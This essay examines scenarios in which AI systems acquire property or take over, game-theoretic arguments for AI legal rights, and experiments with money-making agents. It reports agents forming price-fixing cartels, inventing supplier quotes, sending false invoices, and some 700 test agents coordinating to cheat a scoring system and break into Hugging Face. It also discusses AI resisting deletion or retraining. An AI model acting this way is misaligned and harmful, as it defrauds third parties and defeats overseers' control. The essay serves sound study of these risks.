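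The unintended catastrophe also shows how machines could come to own anything, which was Davidson's question. People in this scenario make friends with their robots, and many come to see owning them as slavery. More and more places give robots the same legal rights as humans. In 2030 robots join the workforce in large numbers, promising to donate their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon become the economy's main producers and consumers, and then a majority of voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food.

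Every step up to this point could be legal. When some of the hungry turn to violence, the robots deliberately kill them "as pests". Critch and Tsimerman can still call the catastrophe unintentional because most victims die of hunger and other side effects.

### Would the law last?

Violence comes late in that story, and a harder question is why it doesn't come earlier. Once machines can defeat any human army, people can no longer enforce their own property rights. In the discussion of his post *on owning galaxies*, Simon Lermen asked readers to imagine being a superintelligence that could keep the universe for itself or give it to slower beings who might later replace it. He thought the superintelligence would probably keep the universe.

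An *AI 2027* co-author replied that money might survive if AI kept following its developers' written instructions, as a good remote worker would. He reasoned that the people in charge would be rich and would want to keep the existing order, and that nobody would have time to design a new one. He agreed that people would get nothing from a misaligned AI. He also quoted the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, in which the richest tycoon still ranks below the tiny group that controls the AI.

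In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that even AI systems that care nothing for humans would have a reason to respect human property. His example is Alaska, whose wealth he puts at about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take all of it, and could easily win a civil war. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards and the economy would collapse. AI systems that robbed humans would likewise have to worry about which of them might be robbed next. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, discusses a world in which machines do all the work and people live on income from land and companies.

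This is a stronger version of Hanson's hope that robots would keep the peace under a shared law. It doesn't require people to have anything left to sell. Assadi contrasts it with Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which assumes that AI systems will want to buy human labour.

A small model, again with invented numbers, shows how the deterrent might work. Suppose humans own a fraction h of all wealth, and identical AI systems own the rest. If the systems seize everything and divide it equally, each becomes richer by a factor of 1/(1 − h). But the seizure also sets a precedent, which gives each system a probability q of later losing all it has. Seizing is worthwhile only if

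(1 − q) / (1 − h) > 1, or equivalently q < h.

The systems should accept almost a 50 per cent risk to seize human property when humans own half of everything, but a 2 per cent risk is enough to deter them when humans own 1 per cent. The systems therefore have less reason to rob people as the human share of wealth shrinks. This protection fails if q is close to zero, which would happen if the systems were sure that robbing humans set no precedent for robbing one another.

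Assadi names the situations in which this could happen. A single dominant AI would have no peers to fear. AI systems that could coordinate almost perfectly wouldn't need property rights to keep the peace. A rule that only AI may own things would mark humans as a separate class. He puts the chance of a sudden burst of software progress, which would make a single dominant AI likely, at 5 to 10 per cent. Otherwise, he expects AI systems to spend years working in human companies under human law, and to inherit that law when human labour becomes obsolete.

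Assadi draws on colonial history for the same point. Conquerors took the most when a far more powerful society suddenly met a weaker one and the two shared no legal system, as in nineteenth-century Tasmania. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't seize his cart. If Assadi is right, human property is safest in the world Kulveit and his co-authors describe, where change is slow and there are many AI systems.

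*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025) disputes this even on optimistic assumptions. In its scenario, early AI systems are fairly kind, the Earth is a protected zone, and something like property rights exists, but the machines' trade is too fast and complicated for people to join. Greedier systems take more resources and make more copies of themselves, so they come to dominate over many generations, which may take only a few years. The essay's guess is that most biological humans would die out within 10 to 80 years. One commenter replied that if it is possible to defend a region of space against any attacker, humans could keep the Earth and lose only the rest of the universe.

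However, greed spreads only if it benefits the greedy, and Assadi argues that other AI systems would punish or avoid a thief. The essay is most persuasive in cases where taking from humans does not alarm anyone else.

A tax might achieve that without theft. Other participants in these debates have imagined AI voters who tax land according to its most profitable use. The owner of a flat with room for several hundred racks of computers would then owe as much tax as if the racks were there, and most people would have to sell. AI systems would owe the same tax on their own land, so they would not see it as a threat to property in general, and the fear that protects Alaska would not protect the flat. People could pay the tax if they owned shares that rose in value as fast as the land, but this would again leave out everyone who had no shares to begin with.

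## 2024 to 2026: What leads AI agents to trade or to steal

Assadi expects AI systems to respect human property because they will have property of their own to protect. At present an AI system can't own anything, because the law treats it as property. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (first circulated in 2024 and published in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2026) that this makes violent conflict more likely. An AI has little reason to avoid a fight if its owner can take all its earnings or plans to delete it anyway.

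Salib and Goldstein focus on moderately powerful AI. Such a system has its own goals, is roughly as capable as humans, and might escape human control but can't be sure of winning. Its owner will want to switch it off or retrain it as soon as a more obedient system is available, and the law will back the owner. The AI therefore has reason to treat the police and the government as opponents too.

### The game without rights

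Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game with illustrative payoffs, in which humans and AIs each either attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. For humans, this includes switching the AI off or changing its goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

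If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans stay peaceful, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful too. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to destroy it. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose humans keep making the AI work for them but treat it well enough that its payoff is 1,500 and theirs is 3,500. The AI would then rather obey than go to war, which is worth 1,000 to it, and humans would rather keep this arrangement than leave the AI alone, which is worth 3,000 to them.

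But the arrangement is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient. They would have less than 2,999 left, so no division would satisfy both sides. Such a right is also hard to believe in, because everything it gives the AI comes from humans, who could later take it back.

### What contracts add

A contract can make both sides richer. Without a court, a buyer who already has the goods does best by not paying, so a sensible seller never delivers. If a court makes defaulters pay damages, both do better by keeping the bargain, and in Salib and Goldstein's example each side gains 3 from every trade.

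The two sides can trade repeatedly, whereas a successful attack ends the game, so gains of 3 can eventually exceed a single gain of 5,000. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001. The AI might supply a vaccine in exchange for computing time, then do the same the next month. It would also need to own what it earned and be able to sue people who damaged it, so Salib and Goldstein propose contract, property and tort rights, much like those of a corporation.

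Courts would enforce only small bargains. They could not enforce a promise never to attack, since a successful attack would leave no court to sue in. The value of future bargains would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

Even so, an AI that expects humans to attack does better by attacking first, so peace depends on trust. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while humans could still easily force AI systems to work for free. Giving up the income from that labor would be a believable sign of good intentions because it would be costly.

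Peace also depends on how long the AI expects to be around. Salib and Goldstein leave this out of their simple model and say that valuing the future less would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only up to a point. If the relationship has a probability d of ending after each trade, the expected gain from trading is

3 + 3(1 − d) + 3(1 − d)² + … = 3 / d.

This exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06 per cent. If d is 1 per cent, trading is worth only 300 in total. If each trade were worth 300, the AI could accept a risk of almost 6 per cent. But an AI that expects its developers to replace it next month may gain very little from the right to sign contracts. Such a deadline makes lawful trade less attractive for the same reason that a deadline led Clippy to steal.

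The game covers only all-out attacks, so it doesn't directly predict whether an AI would commit a small theft. But part of the argument also applies to theft, because a court can fine an AI that owns something, or bar it from business as it might bar a crooked lawyer. Property rights would improve the AI's starting position and give it more to lose by stealing, as in the simple model of theft.

### An AI too strong to need the bargain

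The main objection is that a sufficiently strong AI need not honour any contract. Salib and Goldstein accept this for an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no losses of its own. They write that if such a system comes first, "We are dead either way", with or without AI rights. They reply that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to win that easily.

One reason an AI and humans might bargain rather than fight is that war destroys resources. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each side more than 40 per cent. Humans could widen the range of acceptable bargains by being ready to destroy something the AI values, such as the factories that make advanced chips.

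The other reason is comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein describe a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty, even though Betty is slower, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers, even if it could do the job better, to free its chips for more valuable work.

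Salib and Goldstein concede that this fails if the AI is short of something people need to live. An AI short of energy would do better to seize the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark".

These are good reasons to think that a strong AI might still prefer a bargain, but the bargain could be bad for humans. Suppose the AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of resources. If they fight, the AI can expect to get 79.2 per cent of the original resources and humans 0.8 per cent, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave humans 1 per cent. Nobody would have stolen anything, but humans would have lost nearly all their economic influence, as they do in stories of gradual disempowerment. As the capability gap grows, humans can therefore be left with very poor terms long before the AI stops having a reason to trade.

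Rights might also help a moderately powerful AI save up until it no longer needed humans. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as a duty not to improve its own abilities without human oversight and a duty not to buy weapons or political influence. They accept that delaying a conflict could make it worse for humans, but argue that rights are still more likely to lower the risk than to raise it. Without rights, they regard conflict with a moderately powerful AI as practically certain. If they are wrong about this, and many such systems would go on working without rights, giving them wealth could increase the danger.

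An AI may not need legal rights to hold money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2026) points out that anyone with a pair of cryptographic keys can hold digital currency without a bank account or proof of identity. An AI agent called Terminal of Truths received a wallet containing a little-known digital token and promoted the token online until its holding was worth more than $1 million.

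Marino and Juels warn that no authority can freeze such a wallet or reverse its payments, although exchanges that convert digital currency into ordinary money can check their customers' identities. The AI has wealth to spend, but a court can't easily take it away if the AI breaks the law, which is nearly the opposite of what Salib and Goldstein want. An escaped system therefore seems to start from a better position than it did in Bostrom's book, and it has less reason to obey the law.

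### A year with a vending machine

The AI that Salib and Goldstein imagine calculates its long-term interests and acts on them. Experiments give some idea of how real AI systems behave when told to make money.

The best-known experiments come from Andon Labs, an AI safety company in San Francisco. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes a simulation in which an AI agent runs a vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. One purpose was to measure whether AI could acquire capital, which many dangerous scenarios require. Two models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example because it misread a delivery schedule and never recovered.

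Newer models do much better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,515, or 31 times its starting money. The agent also has to deal with adversarial suppliers, which Epoch AI's summary of the test lists among the difficulties added in the second version.

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) report the June and September rounds, and TechFeed gives the balances for July.

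| Round in 2026 | Result | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, GPT-5.5 always refused |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | Agents agreed on prices and then broke the agreements |
| September | GPT-6 Sol about $10,500, Claude Opus 5.5 about $8,100, Grok 4.7 about $7,900 | None |

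One of the July cartels was very short-lived. The agents were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to TechCrunch, as summarised by Reece (2026). If three machines split 300 customers equally at $2.15, each makes $65. If one charges a cent less and gets all the customers, it makes $192 and the others make nothing. Because price-fixing is illegal, no court would enforce the agreement, so the agents face the same game that Salib and Goldstein want contracts to solve.

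TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces in the July tests, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Opus 5 also invented rival quotes to get lower prices from suppliers. It recognised that price-fixing could violate American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements. Agents could report misconduct to management, but every report got the same automatic reply and led to no action.

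### Did rivals make the agents behave worse?

Agents could fix prices only when they had rivals. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* describes misconduct in general as more pronounced in the Arena than in the solo test. But the Arena also adds a way for agents to communicate and a complaints office that does nothing, so the rivals themselves may not be the cause. The agents in the September round also had rivals, and none of them colluded.

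All three September models deceived their suppliers, which an agent can do without having a competitor. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from the suppliers that sent them, and made this a written policy. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, which is about the closest any of these tests came to theft.

Competition reduced profits. GPT-6 Sol made 27 per cent less in the Arena than on its own, Grok 4.7 made 25 per cent less, and Opus 5.5 made 12 per cent less. In the simple model of theft, lower honest earnings make stealing more attractive. Critch's DAOs also copied one another's dubious practices when these brought in business. The vending results only partly fit this pattern, because the worst behaviour didn't always win. In June, the model that started all the cartels came last. In July, Sol finished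 first even though it paid $655 in refunds over six Arena runs (only about $109 a run) while Opus 5 paid $8.54.

The agents had different reasons for behaving well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, turned down collusion because it thought ethics mattered more than a short-term gain. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that when Opus 4.8 refused to do something unethical, it seemed to be afraid of a penalty. Fear of a penalty can keep an agent honest only where it expects one, so it matters that the complaints office was useless. Anyone who expects many competing AI systems to restrain one another has to explain what happens to one that cheats.

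In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This suggests that Fable 5 is more likely to form cartels, but there are too few runs to be sure. If the two models were equally likely to form them, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten.

Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later proposed it in the same run. It often excused its conduct by saying the customers weren't real, so it may have been less honest in the simulation than it would be in an actual shop. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the researchers tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model's willingness to commit an offence may depend more on how easily somebody could detect it than on how much harm it does. If so, a larger capability gap would have an effect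 the takeover stories don't emphasise, because an AI that became better at hiding its offences would also rule out fewer of them.

### Real customers are harder to find

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month under the name Claudius, with real money and real customers. It lost money. Employees talked it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Few catastrophe stories include humans taking advantage of an AI in this way. For a while, Claudius also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic and Andon Labs gave the shop a newer model and made other changes for a second phase.

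Agents have more to do when they aren't given a shop to run. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. One agent was inactive for more than 40 hours in a row. Another, Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent so many messages that a recipient complained publicly.

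Qwen 3.8 did something that looks like fraud. When email providers blocked its messages, it began invoicing strangers for work it had never done. The invoices totalled more than $12,000, and Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled them. Qwen had a legal business environment, some money and a human sponsor, which the escaped AI of a takeover story lacks, but these advantages didn't keep it honest. It did have poor prospects of earning money lawfully and a very short deadline.

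The seven agents used about $2,800 worth of computing in those three days, an average of $400 each. If they had paid for it from their $300, the average agent would have gone bankrupt before the test ended. An escaped AI with similar abilities would have to raise money quickly just to keep running.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which began on 30 November 2026, tests newer models under stricter rules. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a website and email. The agents had to offer easy refunds and could not send unsolicited messages, so they could not use the tactics of the earlier test.

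All 15 businesses lost money in the 77 hours. One that printed funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503. Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, although it sold nothing. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept some websites' terms of service.

Three days is a very short time to judge a new company, and many human founders would have lost money too. Still, the results bear on how much capability the takeover stories assume. Tegmark's Prometheus does piecework and doubles its money three times a day from its first evening. In late 2026, some of the best public models could grow $500 31-fold in a simulated year with a machine already in place, but failed to find enough real customers in three days to cover their costs.

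### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

The largest known case of AI agents breaking the law together had nothing to do with making money. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult cybersecurity test. Each was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

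METR (2026), an independent evaluator, investigated with the research group Redwood Research and took no payment from OpenAI. The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July, when the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheats. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

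The agents already knew how to work out the expected answers, so they had no need to steal them. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test scored them so that they could fool it. Money would have been little use, since nobody was selling that information. Unlike Bostrom's escaped AI, they also had no bills to meet, because OpenAI was paying for their computers. Having its bills paid removes one motive for an AI to commit crimes, but it doesn't help when the AI wants something that no one will sell to it.

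Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes agents organised in a hierarchy with its own management rules. The agent that set up the board was running out of its computing allowance, so it passed its work to a new agent with more resources, which then assigned jobs to the others.

The vending agents behaved very differently, betraying one another over a cent. The most likely explanation is that they were competing for the same customers, while the agents on the message board were all trying to pass the same kind of test. A cheat that worked for one could work for all, and an agent lost almost nothing by sharing it. Even an agent that was about to run out of resources passed on what it knew.

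The case therefore weakens the hope that a large number of AI systems will keep one another honest. Of the agents on the board, 700 joined the attack and about 500 did not. Whether AI systems check one another depends on whether their interests conflict, and agents from one developer with the same task may have very few conflicting interests. In Alexander's terms, the agents belonged to one faction, which broke into another company's computers without a central plan from any human.

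The agents had far less power than the AI in a takeover story, and investigators could use the agents' messages to reconstruct what they had done. The incident shows that agents can commit a serious offence together while pursuing a narrow goal, but not that these agents were trying to control anything beyond their test scores.

### From cheating to theft

In the June Arena, Fable 5 started every cartel and GPT-5.5 refused every invitation to join one. Both models took the same tests, so differences in wealth, legal standing or the number of rivals are unlikely to explain the gap. The models' abilities or training are more likely causes. This bears on the assumption about agency and goals, because a writer who knows only that an AI is highly capable and has a task to finish can't tell whether it will cheat.

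Cheating on a task is only indirect evidence that an agent would steal. An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut in a test usually breaks no law and takes nobody's property. It gets a better score or finishes the job, and it may suspect that the situation is artificial. A thief has to choose a victim, avoid being traced and find a way to spend the money. Fable 5 fixed prices but would not commit insurance fraud, so a model's willingness to break one rule does not reliably predict which others it will break. But the Hugging Face incident shows that cheating and theft can be connected, because the break-in began as an attempt to cheat on a test.

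Even a very low rate of theft would matter if companies used AI widely enough. For example, if a million AI workers each did ten tasks a day and stole in one task out of every 10,000, they would commit 1,000 thefts a day.
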